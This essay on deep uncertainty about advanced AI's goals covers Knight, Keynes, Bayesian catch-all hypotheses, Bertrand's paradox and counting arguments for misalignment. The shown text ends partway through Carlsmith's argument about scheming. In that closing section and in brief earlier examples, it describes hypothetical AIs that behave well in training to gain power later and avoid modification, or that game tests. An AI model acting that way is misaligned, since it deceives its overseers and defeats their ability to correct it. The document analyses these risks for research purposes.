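# Precise and Imprecise Probabilities for the Unknown Goals of Advanced AI

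## What is deep uncertainty about an AI's goals?

Deep uncertainty about an AI's goals is uncertainty about what a future AI would ultimately try to bring about, when no one has well-founded probabilities for the possible answers. Policy analysts use the term "deep uncertainty" for any question that lacks such probabilities. Economists call it Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished measurable from unmeasurable uncertainty in 1921. *The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024), a report on AI tools as aids to decision-makers, cites a 1921 book by the economist John Maynard Keynes for the idea.

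Many claims about advanced AI rest on a probability that it will have certain goals. A forecast that a highly capable system will be dangerous, for example, depends partly on the system's goals, and no one has observed a system more capable than today's. Some people still give a single probability, while others hold that doing so implies more knowledge than anyone has. Judging between these views requires some terms from probability theory and decision theory.

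### Probability and utility

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). To assign credences consistently, a person starts with a sample space, a list of possibilities of which exactly one is true. A probability function gives a number to each set of these possibilities. No number is negative, the whole list gets 1, and the number for two non-overlapping sets combined is the sum of their separate numbers. Credences can therefore add up to 1 only over a list that leaves nothing out.

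Consider a small example with invented numbers. An observer thinks that a future system has one of two goals. Under hypothesis D, it values what its designers intended. Under hypothesis S, it values high scores on its tests. Her prior (her credences before she takes a given body of evidence into account) is 0.5 for each. She then sees the system pass up a chance to cheat on a test. She judges that a system of type D would do this with probability 0.9 and a system of type S with probability 0.3. Statisticians call these two numbers likelihoods, meaning probabilities of the evidence given each hypothesis. Bayes' theorem combines them with the prior, where P(D | E) stands for the probability of D given the evidence E:

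P(D | E) = P(E | D) × P(D) / P(E) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

*New theory about old evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) states Bayes' rule as a requirement that an agent who receives E adopt these conditional probabilities as her new credences. The rule governs how credences change, but not the choice of 0.5 as a starting value.

A utility function assigns each outcome a number for how much an agent values it. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability if the agent takes that action. Suppose an agent values only digits of pi, and each digit has a utility of 1. One action yields 100 digits for certain. Another yields 300 digits with probability 0.5 and none otherwise, so its expected utility is 150, and an agent that maximises expected utility chooses the second action.

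A final goal is what an agent values for its own sake, and a utility function over outcomes represents it. An agent whose final goal is to calculate pi may also seek electricity, but only as a means, so electricity does not appear in its utility function. Uncertainty about an AI's final goals is uncertainty about which utility function, from a very large space, describes it.

### Why intelligence does not settle the goal

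*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) argues for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent of more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. If so, we can't narrow the space of possible goals by assuming that a sufficiently intelligent system would see that some are foolish. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which can serve any end. A superintelligent system could, for example, have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system may lack the memory for complex motivations, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

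A natural objection is that a highly intelligent agent would discover moral truths and be moved to act on them. Bostrom replies that a system could plan superbly while lacking whatever further faculty it would need to grasp moral facts. His reply succeeds largely because he defines intelligence so narrowly. A philosopher who thinks that full rationality includes responsiveness to moral reasons can accept his thesis and deny only that such a system is fully rational. The narrow definition is the relevant one for prediction, since a powerful planner affects the world whether or not it is fully rational in this sense.

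The orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible and gives no probabilities. Bostrom notes that it makes most combinations of goal and intelligence logically possible, without implying that engineers could easily produce any given one. Someone could accept the thesis and still assign a credence of 0.99 to one goal because she knows how the developers built the system. To conclude that we are ignorant of a future system's goals, we therefore need the further premise that nothing else now known about training methods, present systems or the developers' intentions settles what those goals will be.

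Bostrom lists three ways we might learn something about an advanced AI's goals. Its designers might be competent enough to give it the goal they want. A system copied from a human brain might inherit human motives. And agents with very different final goals might have reason to pursue the same means, such as their own survival, so an observer could predict some behaviour while knowing almost nothing about the final goal.

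The last of these routes depends on keeping uncertainty about goals apart from uncertainty about actions given goals. The probability of an action is a weighted average over goals:

P(action) = P(D) × P(action | D) + P(S) × P(action | S)

How much deep uncertainty about an AI's goals matters for predicting an action depends on how much the probability of that action varies from goal to goal. If an observer cannot say whether her credence in D should be 0.1 or 0.9, but a system of either type would take the action with probability 0.8, then her overall probability for the action is 0.8 whichever credence she uses. If a system of type D would take the action with probability 0.9 and a system of type S with probability 0.1, her overall probability could be anywhere from 0.18 to 0.82. An observer can also know a system's goal without being able to predict its action. For example, someone may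 know that a chess program aims at checkmate and still be unable to name its next move.

### Knight on risk, Keynes on numbers

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, reserved "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed in a group of instances, either by calculation or from statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where no one can form such a group, usually because the situation is "in a high degree unique".

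An earlier chapter of *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* sorts probability judgements by how well the cases behind them can be grouped. Throws of a perfect die are alike in every respect that matters, so one can calculate the chance of a six. Buildings insured against fire differ, but an actuary can still count how many burn. Champagne makers lose a nearly constant share of their bottles to bursting, so they treat the loss as a fixed cost. A manufacturer who wonders whether to enlarge his factory can only make an "estimate", because he has no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances and so nothing comparable to count.

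Knight allowed numbers in such cases, though later writers sometimes cite him as if he had forbidden them. The manufacturer in his example forms an estimate, also estimates how far to trust it, and expresses that confidence as a fraction like any other probability. Knight denied that this fraction measures anything objective. He also thought such cases differ from measurable risks only in degree, because nothing is absolutely unique and one can always form a class by accepting a loose enough similarity.

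Knight wrote that when only a single instance is at issue, it makes no difference to conduct whether the uncertainty is measurable. Measurability is useful when many cases can be pooled, as an insurer does. He added that an intelligent person rarely treats a case as wholly isolated, except when his whole fortune or his life is at stake. Decisions about a system that might cause irreversible catastrophe look like that exception. Knight's conclusion fits awkwardly with how people now use his work, and anyone who thinks that deep uncertainty calls for different conduct in such decisions needs an argument he did not supply.

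Keynes made the more radical claim, in his *Treatise on Probability*, that probability is a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and that this relation often has no numerical value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* on imprecise belief quotes his central statement that there are pairs of probabilities "between the members of which no comparison of magnitude is possible". Keynes drew a diagram with several paths from impossibility to certainty, only one of which has numerical values. Of two probabilities on the same path, the one nearer to certainty is greater. Two probabilities on different paths may not be comparable, meaning that neither is greater and they are not equal.

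Keynes gave the example of three generalisations. The first rests on many experiments, the second on fewer experiments that varied the irrelevant conditions more carefully, and the third on fewer still, though it makes a broader claim. Keynes thought the question of which is most probable has no answer, because the grounds differ in kind. In another of his examples, the barometer is high but the clouds are black, and reason does not settle whether rain is more likely than not. The grounds for hypotheses about AI goals also differ in kind. One hypothesis may draw on an analogy with biological evolution, another on experiments with current systems, and a third on a mathematical argument about simplicity.

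The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1922) replied to Keynes that probabilities may well be numerical even when people cannot assign the numbers, because human logical insight is imperfect. Keynes had already granted that a person can overlook a probability through lack of skill. But he held that rational belief is relative to the reasoning human minds are capable of, so a number forever beyond human insight could not be the degree of belief a human ought to have. Applied to AI, their dispute is about whether present evidence supports an exact probability of a harmful goal, which a better reasoner could find, or supports no exact probability at all. Both sides accept that the calculation is hard, so its difficulty does not settle the dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that it is unclear whether Keynes would have endorsed later theories that represent belief by a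 set of probability functions, because those theories concern strength of belief, while he was writing about a logical relation.

### Do AI goals meet the description?

Knight's criterion, the lack of a reference class, applies fairly well to AI goals. No systems far beyond human ability exist, so we cannot count how many had which goals. As Knight would have expected, there are looser groups: language models that companies have already trained, animals shaped by evolution, human beings, and engineered products in general. These groups suggest different frequencies, and the frequencies do not show which group a future system belongs to. The case is therefore closer to the factory than to the burning buildings, though not at the far extreme, and better evidence about how training shapes goals would change its position.

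Other difficulties arise before anyone looks for frequencies. In the forum post *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, AI researcher Ngo (2023) argues that in unfamiliar domains the hardest part is often knowing which question to ask. A question may be ambiguous. For example, someone a century ago who asked whether humans would be extinct in a thousand years had no view on whether digital humans count. A question may also be ill-posed, like "how heavy is phlogiston?", because phlogiston does not exist.

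The question "What is the system's final goal?" could fail in both ways, since it presupposes that a utility function describes the system usefully and that the function doesn't change. Bostrom mentions possible systems too alien to have anything like beliefs and desires. He also mentions populations of programs that swap memories and rewrite their own personalities until they resemble a "functional soup" more than a society of persons. A system might also behave as if it had different goals in different settings.

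The statistician Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of Bayesian methods, suggested a way to handle such questions in a 1962 discussion, which a statistics blog reprinted as Barnard (2015), *The “catch-all” factor*. Asking for the melting point of californium assumes that it has one, although it might turn straight into vapour or soften like glass. One can still work out a probability for each possible melting point, on the condition that there is one. In the same way, one can ask how probable a given final goal is if the system has a final goal at all. This is legitimate, and most arguments about AI goals do it implicitly, but it doesn't establish how probable it is that the system has a final goal.

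The remaining difficulty Ngo raises is that a person may be unable to conceive of the true answer. Someone two hundred years ago trying to predict the fastest-moving science of 2023 could have listed every science she knew or could imagine and would still have missed computer science. Knight allowed for this too, in a brief remark about occurrences so revolutionary and unexpected that one can hardly call them errors of judgement. Townsend et al. (2024) go further and read his "true uncertainty" as uncertainty about what is possible or impossible, in contrast to statistical uncertainty about what is actual. On that reading, the problem with AI goals lies in the list of possibilities itself, and assigning better probabilities to the goals already listed would not solve it.

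### The catch-all hypothesis

Bayesians can complete an incomplete list of hypotheses by adding a catch-all hypothesis, which is true exactly when all the others are false. Credences over the list can then add up to 1. Savage proposed this in the 1962 discussion and called the catch-all "something else".

The statistician George Barnard objected that Bayes' theorem also needs a likelihood for each hypothesis. No one knows the probability that a penny lands heads given "something else", because "something else" describes no mechanism. Savage conceded that this likelihood is "particularly vague", and called the vagueness an unpleasant reality. He thought the scheme workable if one can believe in good faith that "something else" is rather improbable.

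The example of the two goals shows how much that proviso matters. Suppose the observer gives the catch-all some prior credence and divides the rest equally between D and S. The evidence and its likelihoods under D and S stay as before. The probability that a system with some unimagined goal would pass up the chance to cheat is unknown and could lie anywhere from 0 to 1.

| Prior credence in "something else" | Credence in D after the evidence, if that likelihood is 0 | Credence in D after the evidence, if that likelihood is 1 |
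|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.28 |

If "something else" has a prior probability of one per cent, the missing likelihood hardly matters, but if the prior is one half, the same observation leaves the probability of D anywhere between 28 and 75 per cent. Savage's assurance was reasonable for the melting point of a metal, but few people could say in good faith that their list of possible goals for a kind of mind no one has yet built covers nearly everything.

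In every row of the table, D remains three times as probable as S. Dennis Lindley, another Bayesian in the 1962 exchange, relied on this. He said that a Bayesian result only gives the probabilities among the hypotheses suggested so far, and that anyone may add a new hypothesis tomorrow. His credence in the unlisted hypotheses might be some ε. Barnard answered that ε may be anything up to 1, and that choosing a letter mathematicians use for small quantities "has an emotional significance". He added that two conditional probabilities of one third do not mean the same thing if the people stating them had different lists in mind. Likewise, two researchers who each report a one-third chance that an AI has a dangerous goal may mean different things, because they may have considered different lists of possible goals.

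Coarser categories can remove the need for a catch-all, but they leave vagueness in the likelihoods. "Harmful to humanity" and "not harmful to humanity" together cover every goal, including those that no one has thought of. However, the likelihood of the evidence given a harmful goal is an average over all harmful goals, weighted by their probabilities, and that average includes the unimagined ones.

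Wenmackers and Romeijn's example of a food inspector shows how badly a short list of hypotheses can mislead. The inspector assumes that each dish carries salmonella with probability 1 per cent if a kitchen takes precautions and 20 per cent if it does not. She orders five dishes, and all test positive. On her two hypotheses, the evidence favours the careless kitchen by a factor of 3.2 million, which would usually end the inquiry. Instead, it occurs to her that her test strips may be contaminated. Contamination would make five positives certain, so it fits the evidence about 3,000 times better than carelessness does.

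Bayes' rule applies only to hypotheses already on the list, so Wenmackers and Romeijn try to explain how someone can reason well after thinking of a new one. They divide the catch-all, the hypothesis that nothing on the list is true, into the new hypothesis and a smaller catch-all, and they keep the ratios among the old hypotheses fixed. They represent the catch-all by a set of probability functions instead of inventing a likelihood for it. Abner Shimony had earlier recommended giving the catch-all no numerical prior at all. John Earman had described new theories as "shaven off" from the catch-all's share of probability, but he doubted this picture because later theories would get ever smaller shares and a scientific revolution does more than divide up a remainder. The set-based method fixes how probabilities are reassigned when a hypothesis is added, but it doesn't determine in advance how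 much probability belongs to hypotheses no one has thought of.

*Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* explains that inference by elimination is unwarranted when there is reason to think that there are plausible alternatives no one has thought of. An argument that a system is safe because tests have excluded each harmful goal on a list is an inference by elimination. So is an argument that catastrophe is nearly certain because its author can think of few ways to avoid it.

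Ngo wrote his post about the second kind of argument. Some people report the probability that their model of the world yields, while others first adjust it for what the model may be missing, and the two groups misread each other's figures. He suggests reporting "X% true, Y% false, Z% Knightian uncertainty", with Z estimated from outside the model, based on how long one has thought about the subject and how many successful predictions one has made. A report of 60, 10 and 30 would put the claim's probability anywhere between 60 and 90 per cent. People commonly add Z to "false" because they think whoever makes a claim bears the burden of proof, which Ngo admits is unprincipled. One commenter on the post objected that doubt about a pessimistic model reassures only someone whose prior, without the model, was already reassuring. The objection is sound, because Z doesn't indicate whether the claim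 is more likely to be true or false, so that judgment has to come from the prior.

### Three questions to keep apart

Disputes about what probability to assign to an AI's possible goals often mix three questions, about evidence, belief and action. The question about evidence is which prior, if any, the known facts and the principles of good reasoning support. The question about belief is whether a rational person's uncertainty must be a single probability, even one based on little evidence, or may be a range or set of probabilities. The question about action is how to choose between options, such as releasing a system or holding it back, given the evidence and beliefs.

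Answering one of these three questions does not settle the other two. A strict Bayesian can hold that every rational person has an exact credence while admitting that the evidence permits many different ones. Someone who follows Keynes can deny that any number is correct and still use one to make a decision before a deadline. Knight thought the manufacturer's estimate was not based on any objective probability, but expected the manufacturer to act on it anyway. It makes sense to start with the evidence, because if every informed person had to accept the same prior, there would be much less left to decide on the other two questions.

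## Why does the same ignorance give different probabilities?

The best-known rule for giving everyone the same prior is the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no evidence favoring one over another. Jacob Bernoulli and Pierre-Simon Laplace relied on it in early probability theory, and Keynes gave it its current name. For many questions, there are several natural ways to apply the principle, and they give different probabilities, so two people who know equally little can start from different numbers.

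### Dice, cards and book covers

Someone with no reason to expect one face of a die more than another gives each of the six faces a probability of 1/6, and someone drawing from a shuffled pack gives each of the 52 cards a probability of 1/52. In *Problems for Probability*, Norton explains that dice give unambiguous probabilities because they are perfect cubes and players roll them vigorously. The equal probabilities therefore depend on knowing how the device works as well as on not knowing the result.

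Without such a device, the answer can depend on how finely one divides the possibilities. Shackel and Rowbottom (2020), in *Bertrand's paradox and the maximum entropy principle*, mention the example of a book of unknown colour. Someone who divides the possibilities into "colourful" and "not colourful" gives a colourful book a probability of 1/2. Someone who lists seven colours plus black and white gives it 7/9. In general, each of n possibilities gets 1/n. Splitting one of them in two lowers each of the others to 1/(n + 1) and raises the split one's total to 2/(n + 1), even though no one has learned anything new.

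Using the finest possible division can solve this problem only if such a division exists. A die has one, because its six faces are distinct physical outcomes. Red, however, can be divided into scarlet, crimson and further shades without end, and the same may be true of an AI's possible goals.

### Bertrand's chords

In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a problem that has become the standard objection to the principle. A circle of radius 1 contains an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. A chord is a straight line joining two points on the circle. What is the probability that a random chord is longer than a side of the triangle?

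Each side of the triangle has length √3 and lies at a distance of 1/2 from the centre. A chord at distance d from the centre has length 2√(1 − d²), so it is longer than the side exactly when d is less than 1/2. Bertrand gave three ways to find the probability:

- Endpoints: choose two random points on the circumference and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner is at the first point. The corners divide the circumference into three equal arcs, and the chord is longer than the side only if the second point falls on the arc opposite the first. The probability is 1/3.
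- Radius: choose a random radius and a random point on it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer if the point lies on the inner half of the radius, so the probability is 1/2.
- Midpoint: choose a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The chord is longer if the point falls within a smaller circle of radius 1/2. That circle has area π/4 and the whole circle has area π, so the probability is 1/4.

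All three methods yield a distribution for the same quantity, the chord's distance from the centre.

| Method | What is uniform | Probability that the distance is at most x | Probability of a longer chord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoints | Position on the circumference | (2/π) arcsin x | 1/3 |
| Radius | Distance from the centre | x | 1/2 |
| Midpoint | Area inside the circle | x² | 1/4 |

Shackel (2024) concludes in *Brentano's Solution to Bertrand's Paradox* that the principle of indifference implies that 1/3 = 1/2 = 1/4, because an event has only one probability. He calls this a paradox and not just a refutation because he also thinks the principle has to be true. If it were false, two cards in a shuffled pack could have different probabilities for someone with equal reason to expect either.

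Bertrand's paradox is hard to resolve by rejecting one of the methods. In *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference* (2007), Shackel rejects the midpoint method because all diameters share the same midpoint, so the method gives this infinite family of chords zero probability. But the other methods also give the diameters zero probability, since a chord's distance from the centre has zero probability of being exactly 0. In *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups* (2015), Drory avoids the dispute by excluding diameters from the question, which leaves all three answers unchanged.

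Bertrand thought the paradox arose because "choose at random" is not a sufficient instruction when there are infinitely many cases. But the book example suggests that infinity is not the whole problem, and *A Discretization of Bertrand's Paradox* (2026) presents a version of the chord problem that uses only finite sets of chords.

### Why a uniform distribution does not stay uniform

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's cube factory example shows the cause more simply. A factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 metre, and we know nothing else about them. The probability that the next cube has a side of at most half a metre depends on which quantity we assume is uniformly distributed. If it is side length, the probability is 1/2. If it is face area, which lies between 0 and 1 square metre, the probability is 1/4, because a half-metre side gives a face of 1/4 of a square metre. If it is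 volume, which lies between 0 and 1 cubic metre, the probability is 1/8, because a half-metre side gives a volume of 1/8 of a cubic metre.

Side, area and volume are three parametrisations of the same possibilities, meaning three choices of the quantity used to describe and measure them. Anyone who knows one of the three can calculate the others, so a person who knows nothing about the side knows nothing about the volume either. Yet she cannot treat both as uniform. If side length L has probability density p(L), the density of the volume V is

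p(V) = p(L) × |dL/dV|

If a cube's side L is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its volume V = L³ has density p(V) = 1/(3V^(2/3)). This density is very high for small volumes and falls to 1/3 at the largest, and half of the probability lies in the first eighth of the range. The volume is not uniformly distributed because cubing the side stretches some parts of the range more than others. A linear change, such as measuring the side in centimetres, stretches every part equally and would have left the distribution uniform. *Defusing Bertrand's paradox* (Gyenis and Rédei, 2015) interprets the chord problem as a proof of the general fact that relabelling the possibilities need not preserve their probabilities.

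The wine/water paradox, which the mathematician Richard von Mises discussed, has the same structure. A mixture contains at least as much wine as water, and we want the probability that it is at least three-quarters wine. The proportion of wine lies between 1/2 and 1, and if it is uniformly distributed, the probability is 1/2. The ratio of water to wine lies between 0 and 1, and the mixture is at least three-quarters wine when this ratio is at most 1/3. If the ratio is uniformly distributed instead, the probability is 1/3.

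### Jaynes's argument from symmetry

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, the physicist Edwin Jaynes (1973) proposed applying indifference to problems instead of events, so that if two problems leave a person in the same state of knowledge, she should give them the same probabilities. Bertrand did not specify the circle's orientation, size or position, so if his question has a definite answer, the answer cannot depend on them. Jaynes called the changes that leave a problem the same its transformation group.

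To apply this idea, Jaynes imagined someone tossing long straws at a circle of radius R, and looked for the probability density f of the chord's midpoint. Rotating the circle changes nothing, so f can depend only on the distance r from the centre. Next, he considered a smaller circle with the same centre. A straw that crosses the small circle also crosses the large one, which connects the two distributions, and indifference to size requires them to have the same form. These conditions leave only densities of the form

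f(r) = q r^(q−2) / (2πR^q)

where q is some positive number. The probability of a longer chord is then (1/2)^q. The radius method corresponds to q = 1 and the midpoint method to q = 2, while the endpoint method fits no value of q. Finally, Jaynes considered a second circle of the same size, slightly displaced. One straw can cross both circles, and its two chords have different midpoints. The probabilities for the two circles agree only if q = 1, so the answer is 1/2.

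Jaynes and a colleague, Charles Tyler, tested this by tossing broom straws from a standing position onto a five-inch circle on the floor. The chord lengths from 128 successful tosses closely matched the prediction. Jaynes explained that a person too unskilled to make a straw hit a given circle is also too unskilled to produce systematically different patterns on neighbouring circles, and any pattern other than the predicted one would differ from circle to circle. He applied the same reasoning to card games. A problem about poker hands doesn't specify the order of the pack before shuffling, so the answer must not depend on that order.

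Drory accepts the calculation for straws but denies that the symmetries alone determine the answer. The effect of moving the circle depends on how one selects the chord. Suppose a player throws a dart with a straw impaled on it, then turns the straw until the dart marks the chord's midpoint. If the circle had been slightly to one side, the dart would have landed in the same place but the chord would have been different. Under this procedure, indifference to position requires the same density of midpoints everywhere inside the circle, so q = 2 and the answer is 1/4.

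Drory gets 1/3 from a spinner. The experimenter starts at the centre, spins a needle and walks to the circumference in the direction it points, then spins again to choose the direction of the chord. The problem does not specify which way the experimenter faces before either spin, so both angles must be uniform. Jaynes had excluded this answer because of scale, but only because he described chords by their midpoints rather than by angles, which do not change with the size of the circle.

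Like throwing straws, Drory's second method produces chords directly, whereas darts and spinners select points or directions first. Drory balanced a pointed stick upright on the circumference and let it fall. In 700 attempts it fell across the circle 363 times, and 123 of those chords, or 34 per cent, were longer than the triangle's side. Experiments can therefore support 1/3 as well as 1/2, depending on how the chords are produced, even when they are produced directly.

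Shackel objects that Jaynes answered a narrower question than Bertrand's. Jaynes relied on lines that extend beyond one circle and cut others, which a question about a chord of a single circle doesn't require. Jaynes had written that "we do no violence to the problem" by imagining straws, but Drory's experiments suggest that this does change the problem, since a different physical picture with the same symmetries gives a different answer. Jaynes's method remains useful for working out the probabilities once someone has specified how the chords arise.

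Jaynes admitted that he couldn't see how to apply his method to the wine and water problem. He suspected that it leaves so much unspecified that no distribution could satisfy every symmetry. The cube factory shows how this can happen. A density proportional to 1/L gives the same probabilities whether one works with side, area or volume. For cubes with sides between 1 and 2 metres, it gives a probability of about 0.58 that the side is at most 1.5 metres. But for sides between 0 and 1 metre, the total under the curve 1/L is infinite, so it can't be scaled into a probability distribution.

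### Maximum entropy

Jaynes also championed the principle of maximum entropy, which many objective Bayesians regard as a generalisation of indifference. Entropy is a measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in information theory. For a list of possibilities with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, it is

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy from those consistent with one's information. It can give probabilities where the principle of indifference gives none. For example, if someone knows only that a die averages 4.5 over many rolls, instead of the usual 3.5, maximum entropy gives probabilities that rise from about 0.05 for a one to about 0.35 for a six.

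With a finite list and no further information, the distribution with the highest entropy is the uniform one, so the result still depends on the list. For continuous quantities, the definition of entropy needs a reference measure m, which determines how much each region of the space counts before any information comes in:

H = −∫ p(x) log [p(x)/m(x)] dx

Without further constraints, the distribution proportional to the reference measure m has the highest entropy. For the cube factory, a reference measure uniform in side length therefore gives 1/2, and one uniform in volume gives 1/8. Leaving m out of the formula only hides the choice, because which distribution has the higher entropy then depends on the variable used. Calculated over side lengths, entropy is 0 for the distribution uniform in side length and about −0.43 for the one uniform in volume. Calculated over volumes, it is about −0.90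 for the distribution uniform in side length and 0 for the one uniform in volume.

Shackel and Rowbottom argue that maximum entropy fails to give a unique answer for Bertrand's chords too, even under favourable assumptions. Some objective Bayesians, such as Williamson, don't see non-uniqueness as a problem. Shackel and Rowbottom reply that, without a substantive theory of why several answers are acceptable, "non-uniqueness" is a euphemism for inconsistency. Their reply counts against a rule meant to give everyone the same prior, but much less against someone who never expected a unique prior.

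### Starting from what explains the rest

The philosopher Michael Huemer proposed restricting the principle of indifference to the most explanatorily basic level. If one quantity explains another, a person should spread her probability evenly over the first. Suppose a car travels 100 miles at a steady speed and takes between one and two hours. If she spreads her probability evenly over the duration, the probability that the journey takes at most an hour and a half is 1/2. If she spreads it evenly over speeds between 50 and 100 miles per hour, the probability is 2/3. The car's speed explains how long the journey takes, so Huemer's rule gives 2/3.

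This gives a principled reason to prefer one parametrisation, and it fits the way scientists build models. But it requires knowing which quantity explains the other. If the cube factory cuts blocks to a chosen length, side length is basic and the answer is 1/2. If it pours a chosen amount of metal into an adjustable mould, volume is basic and the answer is 1/8. A person who knows nothing about the factory can't tell which quantity is basic. In other cases, neither quantity explains the other. For example, a wire's electrical resistance is the reciprocal of its conductance, and the two describe the same property equally well, but if one is uniformly distributed over a range, the other is not.

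Shackel's own solution also limits the cases in which the principle of indifference applies. In his 2024 book *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, which shares its title with his earlier article, he uses a more general epistemic principle to set these limits. He considers this solution close to the spirit of Bertrand's view.

### Is the question underspecified?

Bertrand concluded that his question was ill-posed, and many later writers agree. *Thou shalt not say "at random" in vain* (2018) traces the paradox to the choice of which chord coordinates to treat as uniform. *Statistical Contextual Explanation of Quantum Paradoxes* (2025) assigns each answer to a different experimental protocol. In 1994 the philosopher Louis Marinoff distinguished seven questions about random chords and argued that indifference works once we specify which one we are asking.

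*The Principles of Probability* (2025) gives a more modest account of the principle of indifference. Applied to the chord problem, the principle requires only that the distribution stay the same when the circle rotates. For every number from 0 to 1, some distribution with this symmetry gives that number as the probability of a longer chord. On this view, the three answers don't contradict the principle, because it only narrows down the acceptable distributions, but it also doesn't exclude any answer to Bertrand's question.

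Van Fraassen objected that calling the question underspecified gives up the principle of indifference, which was meant to turn an incomplete description into a definite probability. Someone who already knows which quantity is uniform does not need the principle. Shackel adds that not knowing the method of selection is just more ignorance, which the principle should be able to handle. These objections succeed against indifference as a universal rule, but not against using it in cases like dice, where other knowledge identifies the equally likely outcomes.

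If we treat ignorance of the method like any other ignorance, we might also be indifferent between methods. Equal weights for Bertrand's three methods give (1/3 + 1/2 + 1/4)/3 = 13/36. But there are infinitely many other methods, and Shackel argues that different ways of spreading probability over all of them again give conflicting answers. *Solving the Hard Problem of Bertrand's Paradox* (2014), by Diederik Aerts and Massimiliano Sassoli de Bianchi, claimed to find a unique average over every way of throwing a given object. Shackel criticised this construction in detail in his book.

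In *Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox*, Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) defends the average but concedes a central point to Shackel. Sassoli de Bianchi divides the range of a tossed stick's possible positions into segments of equal length and treats each way of tossing the stick as a distribution over that range. The paper proves that the average distribution is uniform if swapping equal segments leaves the weights given to the ways of tossing unchanged. This answers Shackel's worry about different weightings, since all weightings with that symmetry give the same average.

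The proof depends on already knowing which segments are equal, and Sassoli de Bianchi shows that we cannot get this knowledge from indifference. Suppose a distribution had to stay the same both when we swap equal segments and when we stretch or compress parts of the range. The swaps would make it uniform. But compressing the first half of the range into the first quarter, and stretching the second half to fill the rest, would put half of the probability in the first quarter, where a uniform distribution puts only a quarter. No distribution can therefore meet both requirements.

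Sassoli de Bianchi takes the missing notion of size from the physical object. For a stick thrown onto a plane, only one measure on straight lines, apart from a constant factor, is unchanged by shifts and rotations, and it gives a probability of 1/2. Two pebbles tossed onto the circumference give 1/3, and one pebble tossed inside the circle gives 1/4. He considers it largely a matter of taste whether to call the paradox solved or the question incomplete. He and Shackel agree that ignorance alone doesn't determine which ranges of a continuous quantity are equal in size, and this is the mathematical point that matters for choosing a prior.

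Justifying one parametrisation over another therefore requires a further fact, such as how the factory makes its cubes or how someone mixed the wine. Without such a fact, several priors may remain equally defensible. One can then choose a prior by convention or, as the philosopher Seamus Bradley proposes for the cube factory, keep them all as a set.

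## Can the possible goals of an AI be counted?

Many people who expect advanced AI to be dangerous use a counting argument, which infers from "most possible goals have feature X" that "the system's goal will probably have feature X". It relies on the principle of indifference, so it runs into the same difficulty as the cube factory example. Anyone making the argument has to choose a way of measuring the space of possible goals and explain why that measure matches how real systems acquire their goals.

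### The general argument

In its most general form, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A highly capable AI will have a final goal from a very large space of possible goals.
2. Only a tiny share of those goals are aligned, meaning that people would welcome the results if a powerful system pursued them.
3. We have no reason to think that the process that creates the AI favours aligned goals, so we should treat all possible goals as equally likely.
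4. Therefore, the AI's goal will almost certainly be misaligned.

The second premise depends on what "misaligned" means. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) compares several definitions. Richard Ngo and Adam Bales call goals misaligned if they are undesirable from a human perspective, while Leonard Dung calls a model misaligned if its goals don't match the ones its designers want it to have. The paper points out that some misalignment would be unsurprising, and that an argument for human disempowerment needs misalignment in a much stronger sense. Far more goals differ slightly from the intended one than would lead to disaster, so counting the slightly different goals gives little evidence about how many would be disastrous.

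*Counting Arguments and AI*, by Gyges, disputes the third premise. The essay traces the argument through texts by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. In one passage, Yudkowsky considers all minds that a trillion bits can describe and says that any claim about all of them has "two to the trillionth power chances" to be false. This is a fair warning against generalising about all minds, but it gives no probabilities. A later text that Gyges quotes goes further and predicts that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" would do nothing we see as worthwhile.

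Gyges compares this reasoning to the creationist argument that a working protein could never arise by chance. Creationists calculate the odds of getting the whole protein in one random draw, but evolution builds on earlier proteins that already work. Similarly, developers start from existing systems and train new ones on data that people produced. Gyges concludes that incautious developers could cause a catastrophe, not that they are bound to.

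The objection works against anyone who actually imagines a random draw. But another text that Gyges quotes describes an AI's preferences as "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges takes "vanishingly unlikely" as a sign that its authors are comparing the sizes of two sets. They could also have other reasons to doubt that training can steer a system's goals, and those would need their own assessment.

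### Carlsmith's argument about scheming

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) sets out a narrower counting argument that takes training into account. He thinks the general argument neglects people's power to select what they want. For example, engineers build cars even though most arrangements of car parts aren't cars.

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent, makes a long series of small changes that tend to improve the network's score, or reward. Carlsmith asks whether this might produce a schemer, a system that performs well in training as a way of gaining power later. For example, a system that wants to make paperclips might expect its developers to modify it if they discovered this, and so behave well until they could no longer stop it. His argument runs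 roughly as follows:

1. To get high reward without scheming, a system needs a fairly specific goal.
2. A schemer can get high reward with any of a very wide range of long-term goals, provided that scheming is a good way to achieve them.
3. In this sense, there are "more" schemers that get high reward than non-schemers that do.
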